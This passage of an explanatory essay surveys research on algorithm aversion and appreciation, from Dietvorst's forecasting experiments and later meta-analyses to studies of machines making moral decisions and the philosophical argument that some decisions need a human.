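The term comes from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), which reports five experiments. In the first, 361 people at the University of Pennsylvania acted as business school admissions officers. They saw eight facts about each of several real former applicants, such as test scores, essay quality and parents' education, and predicted how successful the student had been, as a percentile of the class. The researchers had also built a statistical model that predicted each student's percentile from the same facts.

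In the experiment's first stage, one group made 15 forecasts and learned the right answer after each. A second group watched the model make 15 forecasts and also learned the right answers. A third made forecasts and saw the model's as well, and a fourth skipped this stage. Everyone then chose whether to rely on the model or themselves for ten more forecasts, earning a dollar for each one within five percentiles of the truth. They had to make one choice for all ten and could not change it later.

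The model's forecasts were clearly better. They had a correlation of .53 with the students' actual results in this task, against .16 for the participants' forecasts. Betting on the model would have earned $1.78 on average and betting on oneself $1.38, so people who chose themselves gave up about 22 per cent of what they could have expected to earn. But participants who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it than those who hadn't. Seeing their own larger mistakes did not significantly discourage them from relying on their own forecasts. People who had seen both sets of forecasts had the best evidence that the model was superior, yet they were among the least likely to bet on it.

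Two of the other experiments, run online with 410 and 1,036 participants, tested whether people had rejected the model because its lead was too small to notice. Participants ranked American states by their number of departing airline passengers and made nearly twice as much error as the model, but seeing the model perform still made them less likely to choose it. Another experiment tested whether people were just vain about their own forecasts, by having 354 people choose between the model and a stranger's forecasts. Again, those who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose it.

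Across the five experiments, 83 per cent of those who saw both the human and the model make forecasts saw the model do better. Dietvorst and colleagues report that even these people were less likely to choose the model than people who had not seen it perform. The difference was statistically significant in three of the four experiments that could test it. The exception was the smaller airline experiment, where the difference could have been due to chance.

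The data count against the idea that people prefer a human because they hope for a perfect forecast and think only a human could make one. In every group that answered a question about this, people thought the model was more likely than they were to be exactly right. Even among participants in the large airline experiment who thought this, those who had seen the model perform were less likely to bet on it than those who had not (55 per cent compared with 63 per cent).

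Watching the model gave participants a more accurate view of it, but they still overestimated their own ability. In the first experiment, people who had seen no forecasts guessed that the model would land within five percentiles of the actual result 47 per cent of the time. The average winnings imply that the real figure was about 18 per cent. People who had watched the model guessed 28 per cent, which was still too high but much closer. They also guessed that their own forecasts would be that close 33 per cent of the time, when the true figure for participants was about 14 per cent.

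That can't be the whole explanation, though. Participants who had seen both sets of forecasts rated the model slightly higher than themselves, at 37 per cent against 32, yet most still bet on themselves. They gave these estimates after betting, so some may have adjusted them to justify the bet, but that would have favoured their own forecasts over the model's. In all five experiments, most people who were equally confident in both forecasters chose the human.

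Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people will be more willing to use algorithms if they don't see them err, as when a doctor consults one out of the patient's sight. This should worry anyone who wants machines to be accountable, because it implies that people would resist a parole score least where nobody published its mistakes.

### When people prefer the algorithm's advice

Four years later, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, reported the opposite preference. They asked 202 people to guess the weight of a person in a photograph, then let them revise their guess after receiving advice. Accurate final guesses earned entry to a $10 raffle. The advice was always 163 pounds, which was one pound off. The researchers told some participants that this was the average estimate of people in an earlier study, and told others that an algorithm had calculated it from those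 people's estimates. Both descriptions were true, because taking an average is a simple algorithm.

The researchers then measured how far each person moved towards the advice:

weight on advice = (final guess − first guess) / (advice − first guess)

Someone who estimates 143 pounds, is advised 163 and then settles on 153 has moved halfway to the advice, giving it a weight of 0.5. A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it completely. The average weight was 0.45 when the advice came from "an algorithm" and 0.30 when it came from people. Giving advice more weight because an algorithm produced it is called algorithm appreciation.

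Labelling the advice as an algorithm's led participants to use it more sensibly, so the result doesn't mean that they were gullible. People generally move only 30 to 35 per cent of the way towards advice. They would usually do better to go halfway, even if the adviser is one person picked at random. The advice here averaged the guesses of 415 people and deserved more weight than that.

Logg and colleagues also found that people preferred an algorithm's advice to another person's when forecasting the popularity of songs and predicting whom a stranger would find attractive. Researchers in the field, asked to predict the results of the attraction experiment, expected people to prefer the human advice. This preference for the algorithm weakened when people chose between its estimate and their own instead of another person's. National security professionals who make forecasts for a living gave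 algorithmic advice less weight than lay people did, which made their forecasts less accurate.

Logg and colleagues point out that later papers have wrongly cited the 2015 experiments as evidence of a general dislike of algorithms. Participants who had not seen the model make mistakes chose it more often than they chose the human. The experiments therefore show how people react after they watch an algorithm err.

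The studies also differed in how much control people had to give up. Logg's participants received advice and made the final judgment themselves, while Dietvorst's had to delegate all ten forecasts or none. The same person could reasonably welcome the first arrangement and refuse the second. For example, a parole board that is glad to have a risk score in the file may still sincerely object to being required to decide cases by that score.

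### Capability and personal treatment

By the early 2020s there were enough experiments on both sides to compare them systematically. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (Qin and colleagues, 2025) combined 442 effect sizes from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. Each effect size measures how strongly people in one comparison preferred AI to a human, or the reverse. The analysis includes the 2015 and 2019 experiments.

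Qin and colleagues propose that people prefer AI only when they think it is more capable than a human and the task doesn't call for treating someone as an individual. MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) says people tend to favour AI for tasks such as detecting fraud and sorting large datasets. In therapy, job interviews and medical diagnosis, they tend to want a human because they feel a human can better recognise their circumstances. According to MIT Sloan's *Why our minds sometimes say no* (2025), patients often prefer a human doctor even when an AI system identifies skin cancer more accurately.

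To test the idea, coders rated 93 kinds of decision on how capable AI seemed and how much personal treatment was needed. People preferred AI where it seemed more capable and the task was impersonal, with an average effect of d = 0.27. They preferred humans in all other cases, with an average of d = −0.50. The statistic d is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. If scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.50 in favour of humans means that a randomly chosen rating of the human will be higher than one of the machine about 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if there were no preference. These tendencies are real but moderate, and many people go against them.

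The supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* breaks the results down further. The figures below come from a check that excluded eight extreme results. Positive numbers mean that people preferred AI.

| | Task seems impersonal | Task seems to need personal treatment |
|---|---|---|
| **AI seems more capable** | 0.27 (106 effect sizes) | −0.43 (27 effect sizes) |
| **AI seems less capable** | −0.47 (92 effect sizes) | −0.36 (181 effect sizes) |

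Most of the evidence for "aversion" is in the bottom row, where the machine seems worse than a person. Preferring the human there is ordinary distrust. Only the top right cell fits the strict definition, in which people turn down a machine that seems better, and it contains 27 of the 406 effect sizes. There is therefore much less evidence for the central puzzle than the headline number of studies suggests. That evidence is fairly consistent, with an estimated 80 per cent of new studies of this kind expected to find effects between −0.67 and −0.19, all of them aversion. For capable AI doing impersonal tasks, the range is −0.14 to 0.67, so some studies would still find a slight preference for humans.

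The theory fits some of the founding experiments better than others. It correctly predicts that people will appreciate an algorithm's help in guessing a weight from a photograph, which is impersonal and seems suited to calculation. Forecasting the number of airline passengers leaving Ohio is also impersonal, yet watching the model forecast such numbers put people off. The theory can explain this only if the model's mistakes made it seem less capable. Predicting whom someone will find attractive is highly personal, yet Logg's participants preferred the algorithm's advice. However, they were judging on behalf of a stranger and might have felt differently about their own love lives.

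The preference for a human also seems to depend on personal treatment rather than emotion. Thirteen coders separately rated how emotional and how analytical each decision was, and no combination using those ratings reliably predicted when people would prefer AI. A parole hearing may be distressing, but this evidence suggests that the stronger objection to a machine would be that it treats the prisoner as one of a type.

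Several other factors changed the results. Appreciation of AI was stronger for physical robots than for software, and for attitudes than for behaviour. It was also stronger when separate groups judged the human and the machine than when the same people compared them directly. Aversion was stronger in countries with high education and internet use, while appreciation was stronger in countries with low unemployment. Jackson Lu, one of the researchers, suggests that people who fear AI will replace them are less likely to welcome it. If he is right, the fear for jobs that shows up in polls also affects how people judge the machine's work. Comparing countries can't establish this, because those with low unemployment differ from others in many ways.

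Another weakness is that the ratings came from the researchers' coders, as MIT Sloan explains, so the analysis compares participants' preferences with other people's impressions of the task. A coder who shared the participants' prejudices might rate AI as incapable wherever participants disliked it, which would make the theory look stronger than it is.

### Mistakes that people hold against a machine

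Dietvorst's experiments are the clearest evidence that people judge the mistakes of machines and humans by different standards. In the first experiment, participants rated their confidence on a scale from 1 to 5. Confidence in the model averaged 3.04 among those who had seen no forecasts and 2.49 among those who had seen the model's. Participants' confidence in their own forecasts averaged 2.70 among those who had made none and 2.47 among those who had made some, a difference small enough to be chance. Seeing the model perform lowered confidence in it in all four experiments that tested this, while seeing the human perform lowered confidence in the human in only one, in which the human was a stranger.

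The large airline experiment suggests that people do notice their own mistakes. Participants who had seen no forecasts expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states perfectly and themselves to rank 17. Those who had watched the model expected it to get 15 right, and those who had made forecasts themselves expected to get 8 right. (The model actually got 6 right and the participants 2.) Experience halved both expectations, but confidence in the model fell significantly while confidence in oneself hardly changed, so participants seem to have minded their own errors less than the model's.

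People may prefer the human partly because they expect a human to improve. In four of the experiments, Dietvorst and colleagues asked participants to compare the model with the human forecaster on several abilities, using a scale from 1 (the model is much better) to 5 (the human is much better). Participants thought the model was better at weighing information consistently (averages between 2.05 and 2.49), but that the human was better at learning from mistakes (averages between 3.67 and 3.91) and at improving with practice.

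It makes sense to forgive a mistake more readily when the forecaster will learn from it and improve, because a forecaster who cannot learn will presumably repeat it. Later experiments by Taly Reich, Alex Kaju and Sam Maglio, and by Benedikt Berger and colleagues, followed up on this idea and found that people relied more on an algorithm after seeing evidence that it learns.

The participants were right that the model would not learn from its mistakes, since it did not change during the experiment. But they were too hopeful about their own learning, at least in the short run. In the experiment where all 206 participants received feedback on both forecasters, their average error was 29.1 percentiles over the 15 practice forecasts and 28.6 over the next ten, so the feedback barely improved their predictions of students' success. The experiment did not test whether people learn from errors over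 years of practice, but a parole board that forgives its own mistakes because it will learn from them ought to be able to show that it has learned from earlier ones.

### Being an unusual case

A person may also accept that a machine is right on average but doubt that it will be right about her. Chiara Longoni and colleagues argued in 2019 that patients resist medical AI because they expect it to overlook what is unusual about them. Participants in Dietvorst's experiments similarly thought a human would be better than the model at treating each student individually, but they saw no such advantage when the task was about states.

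A statistical system that draws on data from enough people can capture quite individual tastes. Sunstein and Gaffe describe an algorithm that predicts which jokes a person will find funny better than her friends and family can, by matching her reactions with those of many others who share her sense of humour. In a separate 2019 study, people rated predicting how funny a joke is as one of the tasks for which they trusted algorithms least. People became more willing to use the joke algorithm when they learned how it worked.

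Two critics of Longoni, Mark Pezzo and Jason Beckstead, replied that patients do prefer AI provided that it is better than the human. If they are right, enough extra accuracy can outweigh patients' feeling of being unusual. Qin found that people lean towards a human for personal tasks even when the machine is capable, but this result doesn't show how much accuracy they would give up.

The patient's doubt also combines two worries. One is that the machine will miss a relevant fact, such as a rare allergy. Its developers can answer that by adding the fact or showing that it makes no difference. The other is that being processed as a data point is demeaning even if the diagnosis is correct. Lu gives the second worry some weight, describing a basic desire to see oneself as unique, and greater accuracy would not satisfy that desire.

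### What people pay to keep control

The control premium is how much worse an expected result people will accept in order to make a decision themselves. David Owens, Zachary Grossman and Ryan Fackler measured it in 2014 by letting people bet on either themselves or a partner to answer a quiz question correctly. They separately asked how likely each was to succeed, to distinguish overconfidence from a desire for control. The average participant gave up between 8 and 15 per cent of expected earnings to keep control. Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Holger Herz found in the same year that most people value the right to decide beyond what it earns them. Sebastian Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues, quoted by Sunstein and Gaffe, also concluded from a later experiment that people will "pay a control premium to make their own choices".

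Owens's experiment found that people will pay to avoid delegating even to another person, so part of what looks like resistance to machines may be reluctance to delegate to anyone. Dietvorst's experiments fit this explanation, because people were more willing to bet on the model when the alternative was a stranger's forecast than when it was their own. This evidence is only suggestive, since it compares two separate experiments. The desire for control also can't explain all of the resistance, because seeing the model err made people less willing to bet on it even when the alternative was a stranger's forecast.

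Sunstein and Gaffe suggest several reasons why people want to make their own decisions. They may value choice for its own sake or believe that they know best what suits them. They may want to be responsible for the result, even a bad one. They may also want practice at choosing, and accept some mistakes now to choose better later. Others would gladly hand over decisions about their pensions or medical care, because they find choosing stressful or want someone else to blame.

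In *Beyond algorithm aversion*, Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen (2025) report three experiments with 841 participants, who compared human and algorithmic decision-makers in financial and romantic matters. The decision-makers differed in how much control they left to the participant and how much benefit they promised. The researchers found little sign that people reject algorithms by default. Participants cared about both control and benefits, and weighed them differently in financial and romantic decisions.

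The control premium explains some objections to delegation much better than others. A patient who lets a machine decide her treatment gives up a choice she had, as does a parole board member who defers to a machine's score. But a prisoner seeking parole never had that choice, nor did a taxpayer who tells a pollster that AI should have no part in parole. If they object to the machine, the control premium is not the reason, unless they feel they have more influence over a human board.

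### The right to adjust the answer

If people mainly want some control, leaving them a little may be enough to get them to use an algorithm. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey tested this in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016), with three experiments in which people chose between their own forecasts and an algorithm's and earned money for accuracy. Some could use the algorithm's forecasts only unchanged, while others could adjust them, in some cases by only a few points. People were much more willing to use the algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts. The size of the adjustment allowed made little difference, so they seem to have cared more about having some say in the result than about how much they had.

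Companies that don't use algorithms for forecasting would gain from adopting one and letting employees adjust its forecasts slightly. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* cites a survey of 240 firms in which many did not use forecasting algorithms, and those that did made fewer errors. People's adjustments often make an algorithm's forecasts worse, but a tight limit keeps the damage small. In the business school task, the model was off by about 22 percentiles on average and the participants by about 27. If participants could move the model's forecast by no more than two percentiles, their average error could not exceed about 24 even if every adjustment went the wrong way, so they would still do better than on their own.

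People also seem more willing to accept an algorithm when they can influence how it is built. Sunstein and Gaffe cite a study in which letting people choose the training method increased their acceptance of the algorithm about as much as letting them change its output.

Freedom to overrule has a cost when nobody limits it. Sunstein and Gaffe make the point about algorithms that are easy to understand, which people are readier to use and also readier to overrule. Overall accuracy is then

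accuracy = (share of cases using the algorithm × accuracy in those cases) + (share left to people × people's accuracy)

Suppose an algorithm is right in 80 per cent of cases and people in 70 per cent, and each decides half the cases. Overall accuracy is 75 per cent. Now suppose a clearer design persuades people to use the algorithm in 70 per cent of cases, but they wrongly overrule it often enough to lower accuracy in those cases to 76 per cent. Overall accuracy falls to about 74 per cent, even though people use the better method more often. These numbers are invented, and with fewer wrong overrides the clearer design would raise overall accuracy.

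Companies could also abuse the finding about small adjustments, since it gives them an easy way to get their software accepted. A parole board member who can change a risk estimate from 30 per cent to 28 per cent may feel that she made the decision, even though she had no control over whether the prisoner was released. Anyone who thinks a human should decide would want to know whether her adjustments ever change an outcome.

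### When aversion is a mistake

Sunstein and Gaffe's three uses of the term also help to show when aversion is an error. Preferring a person is plainly sensible when the person does better, and may or may not be when nobody has compared the two. When the algorithm does better, the preference appears to be a serious mistake, though they note that there may still be a good reason to favour the human in a particular case.

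One reason people prefer a human is that an algorithm can be better than most people without being better than everyone. In research on bail that Sunstein and Gaffe cite, algorithms did better than 90 per cent of judges and worse than the top 10 per cent. A judge in the top tenth would be right to trust herself, but a judge in the bottom half may be just as sure that she belongs there, and neither a defendant nor a court administrator can easily tell the two apart in advance. Without a record of each judge's results, a general rule of trusting judges over the algorithm would make decisions worse overall.

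An algorithm can also be designed for a different goal from its user's. Researchers found that ride-sharing drivers often ignored an app's recommendations about where to go, especially when these conflicted with their own experience or with what other drivers were doing. The app was designed to make the best use of all drivers together, not to maximise each driver's income, so some of those who ignored it may have been protecting their earnings. In another study, experienced IT staff overruled an algorithm when they foresaw damage to other parts of the company's systems. They believed the algorithm left out these consequences, and an accuracy score that also left them out could not show whether the staff were right.

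Finally, people may care about something besides accuracy. Sunstein and Gaffe accept that someone may reasonably want to take responsibility for her own life, and plan her own holiday or choose her own treatment even if she chooses worse. That defence is strong when her choice affects only her. It is much weaker for a parole board member, whose extra mistakes harm the prisoners she wrongly detains and the victims of those she wrongly releases. Others believe that certain decisions morally require a human. Sunstein and Gaffe treat this belief partly as a rule of thumb that better evidence might dislodge, and they adopt the phrase "tragedy of algorithm aversion" for the possibility that people resist algorithms most where mistakes can take away someone's life or liberty. This is a tragedy only if accuracy matters most in those decisions, which people who hold the belief deny.

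Where aversion is a mistake, Sunstein and Gaffe recommend demonstrating clearly and vividly how well algorithms perform. Dietvorst's results give reason to doubt that this will be enough. His participants saw the model's performance case by case, usually saw it do better than the human, and still turned away from it. A summary such as "wrong in 30 cases where the board was wrong in 40" might work better than showing individual mistakes, because it puts the human errors beside the machine's. But this requires a record of the human errors, and few institutions keep one.

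### Whether aversion has faded since chatbots

Qin's meta-analysis can't show how chatbots have affected attitudes, because it includes no articles from after 2022, the year ChatGPT came out. *Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) offers better evidence of change. It combines 440 effect sizes from two decades of experiments on how consumers respond to AI, with 76,142 participants in total. On average, people were mildly averse to AI (d = −0.21), but the aversion has shrunk over time and is close to zero in the most recent years, particularly in judgements of competence and performance.

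That pattern suggests that people now think better of AI's abilities, as one would expect if doubts about those abilities drive much of the resistance. It is consistent with Gallup's finding that more Americans now think AI does about as well as a person at several tasks. But a meta-analysis from 2025 can include only a couple of years of experiments run since ChatGPT's release, and the decline may also reflect changes in the tasks and methods that researchers chose. Zehnle and colleagues argue that resistance is often an artefact of how researchers study it, and they find smaller effects in more realistic experiments. Only 67 of their 440 effect sizes measure behaviour.

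Sunstein and Gaffe cite work by Jennifer Logg and Rachel Schlund, who found that people use algorithmic advice more consistently when making actual judgements than when imagining them. Schaap and colleagues note research in which people's stated preference for human advice did not predict whether they used the advice. If these findings hold up, surveys and hypothetical scenarios exaggerate how often people will refuse a machine.

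The two meta-analyses disagree about robots. Qin and colleagues found more appreciation for physical robots than for software, whereas Zehnle and colleagues found that robots provoked the most negative responses. The difference may come from the mix of robots studied, since a machine that carries plates in a restaurant is very different from one that patrols a street.

An average near zero can also hide strong feelings in both directions. Zehnle and colleagues found more negative responses in transport and public safety than in business and management, and parole is closer to public safety than to business. Americans' general worry about AI has stayed high while the aversion measured in experiments has fallen. People can come to believe that a machine is competent and still object to some of the decisions it makes.

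## Decisions that people think only a human should make

Weizenbaum's objection that some decisions should stay with people would still apply if machines made fewer mistakes. Psychologists have tried to measure how common this objection is and why people hold it. France wrote a version of it into law in 1978.

### Life-and-death decisions

The best-known evidence comes from *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (Bigman and Gray, 2018), which reports nine studies of Americans and Canadians recruited online. In most of them, some participants read that a person would make a life-and-death decision and others read that a machine would. Both groups then rated from 1 to 5 whether it was appropriate for this decision-maker to decide, whether it should be the one to decide, and whether someone should forbid it from deciding. The researchers combined the answers into a score for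 how permissible participants found it for that person or machine to decide.

A human driver scored 4.33 for emergency decisions on the road, and a computer program scored 2.80. A state committee scored 3.42 for parole decisions, and a computer called CompNet scored 1.80. Both gaps are about 1.6 standard deviations, roughly three times the average preference for humans in Qin and colleagues' meta-analysis.

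The parole study probably exaggerates the gap. Participants read that parole depends partly on the prisoner's remorse and on emotional testimony from victims. They also read that the committee included legal and mental health experts, whereas CompNet was a supercomputer that government agencies use for calculations, estimates and decisions. A reasonable person could conclude that CompNet was unsuited to parole decisions without thinking that only a human should ever make them.

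Participants might also have assumed that a machine would decide badly, so later studies told them the outcome. In one story, a car has hit a child called Jason, who will probably be paralysed unless he has an operation that carries a 5 per cent risk of killing him. His parents cannot be reached. When a doctor chose the operation and Jason died, the doctor scored 2.81, while a computer that made the same choice scored 1.91. When he recovered completely, the scores were 3.43 and 2.71. In a study about a drone strike on a suspected terrorist, success likewise raised the ratings of both the colonel and the computer but did not significantly narrow the gap between them.

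However, one good outcome may be luck, and people who object to a machine after a single success might not object to one with a long record of success. Bigman and Gray therefore asked 201 people whether a doctor or a computer should decide about Jason's operation. When both had a success rate of 75 per cent, 7 per cent of participants chose the computer. But 72 per cent chose it when its success rate was 95 per cent and the doctor's was still 75 per cent.

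Most people in this experiment gave up their preference for a human once they could see how much more often the human would fail. The other 28 per cent still chose a human who fails in 25 cases out of 100 over a machine that fails in 5. They are the clearest examples in these studies of people who object to a machine deciding even when it is more accurate, though some of them may simply have doubted the figures.

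The computer's success rate mattered much less when people did not have to choose between it and a doctor. In another version, each participant read about either the doctor or the computer, along with the average success rate for doctors. Raising the decision-maker's success rate from 75 to 95 per cent did not significantly change the ratings. The expert computer scored slightly lower than the average doctor, at 2.63 against 2.94, though that gap could be due to chance. Pollsters usually ask about a machine on its own, so polls may record more resistance than people would show if they had to choose between two known error rates.

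### What people think a machine lacks

Bigman and Gray suspected that people object because they think machines lack a proper mind. They asked participants to rate two aspects of mind, agency (thinking and planning) and experience (feelings such as fear, pain and compassion). In the parole study, the committee scored 3.88 for agency and 3.70 for experience, while CompNet scored 2.73 for agency and only 1.20 for experience.

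Differences in perceived mind accounted statistically for about 60 per cent of the gap in permissibility between CompNet and the committee. In both studies of Jason's operation, no significant gap remained once the researchers took perceived mind into account. But this kind of analysis cannot rule out that people are less willing to credit a machine with a mind because they dislike the idea of it deciding.

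A better test varies how much mind the decision-maker seems to have. Some participants heard the medical computer describe its emotions in an expressive voice, while others heard it say in a flat voice that it had none. The expressive version raised the computer's score for experience from 1.14 to 1.95, but the difference in permissibility was small enough to be chance. Bigman and Gray suggest that an emotional machine seemed eerie, which cancelled out any benefit. A simpler explanation is that most participants didn't believe the computer had emotions, since 1.95 is still a very low score.

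The researchers had more effect on participants' judgments when they varied the mind of a human. Participants found it less permissible for a colonel to decide on a drone strike if he had little capacity for feeling (2.76 against 3.24) or for thought (2.71 against 3.27). People therefore seem to want whoever makes a moral decision to have these capacities, and being human doesn't guarantee them.

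People may also expect a machine to reach different decisions than a human would. In *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, Myers and Everett (2025) found that people expect such advisers to favour whatever produces the best total outcome, and that they distrust advisers that do. Someone who fears that a machine would sacrifice one patient to save two others is worried about its values, and might accept a machine with different ones.

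The simplest way to reduce resistance was to give the machine a smaller role. Of 100 people asked who should decide about Jason, 4 chose the computer, 32 the doctor alone, and 64 the doctor with the computer's advice. The results are similar to those of the Quinnipiac University poll on medical scans, although a larger share of people here wanted no computer at all than in that poll.

The nine studies do not establish whether people resist machines because the decisions are moral. Bigman and Gray did not include comparable nonmoral decisions, and they acknowledge that people might resist machines there too. Their participants were also judging other people's emergencies. Parents whose own child needed the operation might care more about the success rate, or they might prefer a doctor even more strongly.

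### Enforcing a rule that people have already made

Some moral work involves upholding rules that someone else has set, rather than deciding what is right. For example, a clothing manufacturer that has banned forced labour must check whether its suppliers obey the ban. Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues (2026) call this moral compliance in *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* Across their five studies, consumers rated AI more favourably than humans in this role.

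Consumers seem to prefer AI here because they suspect human inspectors of ulterior motives, such as pleasing the sales department or protecting a friend. They assume that software has nothing to gain. So although people object to a machine's lack of human feeling when it decides whether to operate on Jason, they may see that lack as an advantage when it enforces a rule.

People could be too trusting of such software. It has no career to protect, but the company that buys it has its own interests and can choose which violations the software looks for. Nyilasy and colleagues say that acceptance of such systems depends on transparency and safeguards.

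Applying a rule is also hard to separate from making a moral decision. A program can check whether a prisoner has served the half of their sentence that the law requires before a parole hearing, and this involves no moral judgement. But if the law tells the board to refuse anyone who poses an "unreasonable" risk, somebody has to judge how much risk is morally reasonable before a program can apply the rule. A government could hide that judgement in the program's risk threshold and win public acceptance for the program by calling it a compliance tool.

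### Weapons that choose whom to kill

Opponents of autonomous weapons take the objection to its most absolute form. They hold that no machine should decide to kill a person, however good its record. In *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) tested how widely people apply this principle. They surveyed 9,000 people in January 2026, 1,000 each in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States.

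Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 (not at all appropriate) to 7 (completely appropriate). Three involved lethal force, ranging from identifying targets for air strikes to a defence system that finds and destroys enemy units without human intervention. The rest were non-lethal uses, such as analysing satellite images to find supply routes. To measure principled opposition, the researchers also asked whether machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control, whether autonomous weapons violate fundamental ethical norms, and whether using them is morally unacceptable.

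The fully autonomous lethal system was the least popular use in every country. Support fell as the human role shrank, more steeply for lethal uses. But average support for the autonomous system was below the scale's midpoint of 4 only in the United Kingdom (3.89). Many people evidently dislike such weapons less than campaigners do, or dislike them but consider them necessary. People who saw greater risks in AI supported military AI slightly more, perhaps because they feared that rival countries would have it.

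Principled opposition was almost unrelated to people's support for the six uses taken together. Its association with opposition to the autonomous lethal system was about eight times as strong, although belief in AI's benefits still mattered about four times as much as principled opposition did. Jungherr and colleagues had not planned this second analysis, so it deserves some caution. It suggests that people who hold the principle apply it to machines that kill on their own but not to machines that advise soldiers.

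These results look milder than those of Bigman and Gray, whose participants gave a computer in charge of a drone strike an average of only 1.90 out of 5. But that strike was on a crowded suburb, and in one version it killed four children on their way to school, whereas the survey described a defensive system attacking enemy units on a battlefield. People seem to react partly to who might die, which would be irrelevant under a principle against all machine killing.

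### The argument from recognition respect

These studies show that some people object to machines on moral grounds, but not whether those people are right. *Bearing the Moral Weight*, by the philosopher Susienka (2026), is one of the more developed defences of their objection. It focuses on people who already have duties to those they decide about, such as judges to defendants and doctors to patients.

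1. A person facing a life-altering decision is owed recognition respect.
2. Showing that respect requires a decider who grasps what is at stake for this particular person and bears the weight of the decision.
3. A machine cannot do this.
4. Therefore a machine that makes the decision leaves the person without the respect they are owed, even if it decides correctly.

Susienka takes the idea of recognition respect from the philosopher Stephen Darwall, who described it in 1977. It means treating someone as a person whose standing must count in decisions about them. People do not have to earn it, so a defendant who has done something terrible is owed it as much as anyone.

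Bearing the weight of a decision involves more than being answerable for mistakes. A judge who bears it makes the sentence her own judgement, knowing what it will do to the defendant. Susienka argues that if she just reads out a program's sentence, nobody has taken responsibility for applying it to him, even if she could have reached the same sentence herself.

For the third premise, Susienka relies on several philosophers who hold that moral judgement requires self-consciousness, imagination or a certain kind of lived experience. A machine cannot go to prison or lose a child, so it does not share the vulnerability that lets one person take another's situation seriously. She accepts that AI systems are agents in the limited sense that they pursue goals and respond to their surroundings. Even if machines could one day bear moral weight, she thinks people would still have to ask whether they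 should hand over to them the duties people owe one another.

She weakens her case by adding that probability gives no information about any individual. If 30 out of 100 prisoners with similar files reoffended, a board has learned something about the next prisoner with such a file, and experienced board members also reason from earlier cases. Her better point is that a prisoner can reasonably want the board to consider more than the features he shares with others. But this supports a fuller assessment, and it would apply equally to a human who looked only at the file.

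Susienka also sees a loss for the people who make the decisions. A judge who has to impose a cruel sentence may begin to question the law that requires it. A program will not question the law even after imposing thousands of such sentences, and the people who run it may never look closely enough at one case to be troubled by it. This part of her argument does not depend on what defendants want.

### A hurried official

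The second premise sets a standard that many human decisions fail to meet. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) discusses a plan in Nevada to use generative AI in rulings on unemployment benefits. The tool would read hearing transcripts and documents and recommend whether to approve, deny or modify a claim. A human referee would review the recommendation and sign it if she agreed. The plan was meant to cut the process from three hours to five minutes.

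The referee is human, but in five minutes she could hardly grasp what losing the benefit would mean to a particular claimant. Agreeing with the tool would also be much less trouble, because if she disagreed, she would have to revise the document and the state agency would investigate the discrepancy. By Susienka's standard, this claimant would be no better off than one whose claim a machine decided alone.

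Susienka anticipates this problem. She doubts that people who can overrule a machine would often do so, and she cites the legal scholar Karen Yeung's warning that they can become "moral crumple zones", who absorb the blame for a system they only partly control. Susienka could add that the referee, unlike the tool, can pay attention. That is a good reason to give the referee more time, but it does not show that the referee's signature gives the claimant anything valuable while she has only five minutes.

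The argument therefore supports only human decisions that are made attentively, and these take much longer. If an attentive ruling takes three hours, a state could issue 36 five-minute rulings in the same time, and claimants waiting for money to pay their rent might prefer a quick answer. Susienka accepts that a society might choose AI over long delays, provided it recognises what it is giving up.

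### A lottery for organs

Suppose two patients need the same liver and doctors find no medical reason to favour either. Drawing lots may be the most respectful way to choose, because it treats their lives as equally valuable, even though it involves no understanding of the patients and nobody bears the weight of choosing between them. If so, a process without a mind can settle a life-and-death question without degrading anyone.

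One could reply that a lottery still leaves the moral tasks to people, who judge that the patients have equal claims, choose the lottery and explain the result to the patient who loses. But a legislature could also deliberate carefully before adopting an algorithm, and a doctor could explain its results with just as much compassion. If choosing a fair procedure is enough with a lottery, it is not obvious why it is never enough with an algorithm.

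A better reply is that a lottery does not assess the patients, so it cannot insult the loser by underestimating her. A program that ranks patients by their expected years of life does assess them, and the loser could fairly ask who decided that her remaining years counted for less. This reply narrows the second premise, which would then require an attentive human only when the decision depends on a judgement about the person. That includes sentencing and parole, but not a draw between equal claims.

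The reply leaves many cases in dispute. Transplant services, for example, already use formulas that combine facts such as medical urgency and waiting time. Such a formula is closer to a lottery if the public has debated and approved the priorities it applies, but closer to a judge if contested views about whose life is worth saving are hidden in it.

### A defendant who would rather have the machine

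Suppose a defendant belongs to a group that local judges have treated harshly for decades, and she wants to accept an offer to have a machine decide her case. It would be strange to insist on a human judge for the sake of her dignity when she has good reason to think the judge will not respect it.

Susienka accepts that people who have suffered biased treatment may prefer an AI judge, and she does not want to stop them from having one. This concedes a lot, because it means that a person can give up recognition respect in exchange for a fairer result. Her argument still counts against forcing an AI judge on defendants who want a human one. Her worry about what happens to judges who stop judging also remains, since a defendant cannot accept that risk on everyone's behalf.

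There is some evidence that people who expect human bias are more open to machines. In experiments published in 2021, Yochanan Bigman and colleagues asked people in the United States and Singapore about deciding who should get scarce medical care during the COVID-19 pandemic. Emphasising inequality in medical outcomes increased participants' preference for an algorithm. In the compliance studies by Nyilasy and colleagues, people also preferred AI when they suspected humans of ulterior motives. Susienka cites a 2021 poll in which more than half of Europeans supported replacing some legislators with AI, and suspects that mistrust of other people was partly responsible.

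Such preferences show what people think of the human alternative, and people can be wrong about the machine. According to Susienka, COMPAS, the risk score at issue in the Wisconsin case, more often wrongly labelled Black people as likely to reoffend and white people as unlikely to. Its owner rejects many of the criticisms, and the dispute depends partly on how one defines fairness. A defendant who chooses a program to avoid biased judges could face the same bias if the program learned from those judges' decisions.

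### From the French law of 1978 to Article 22

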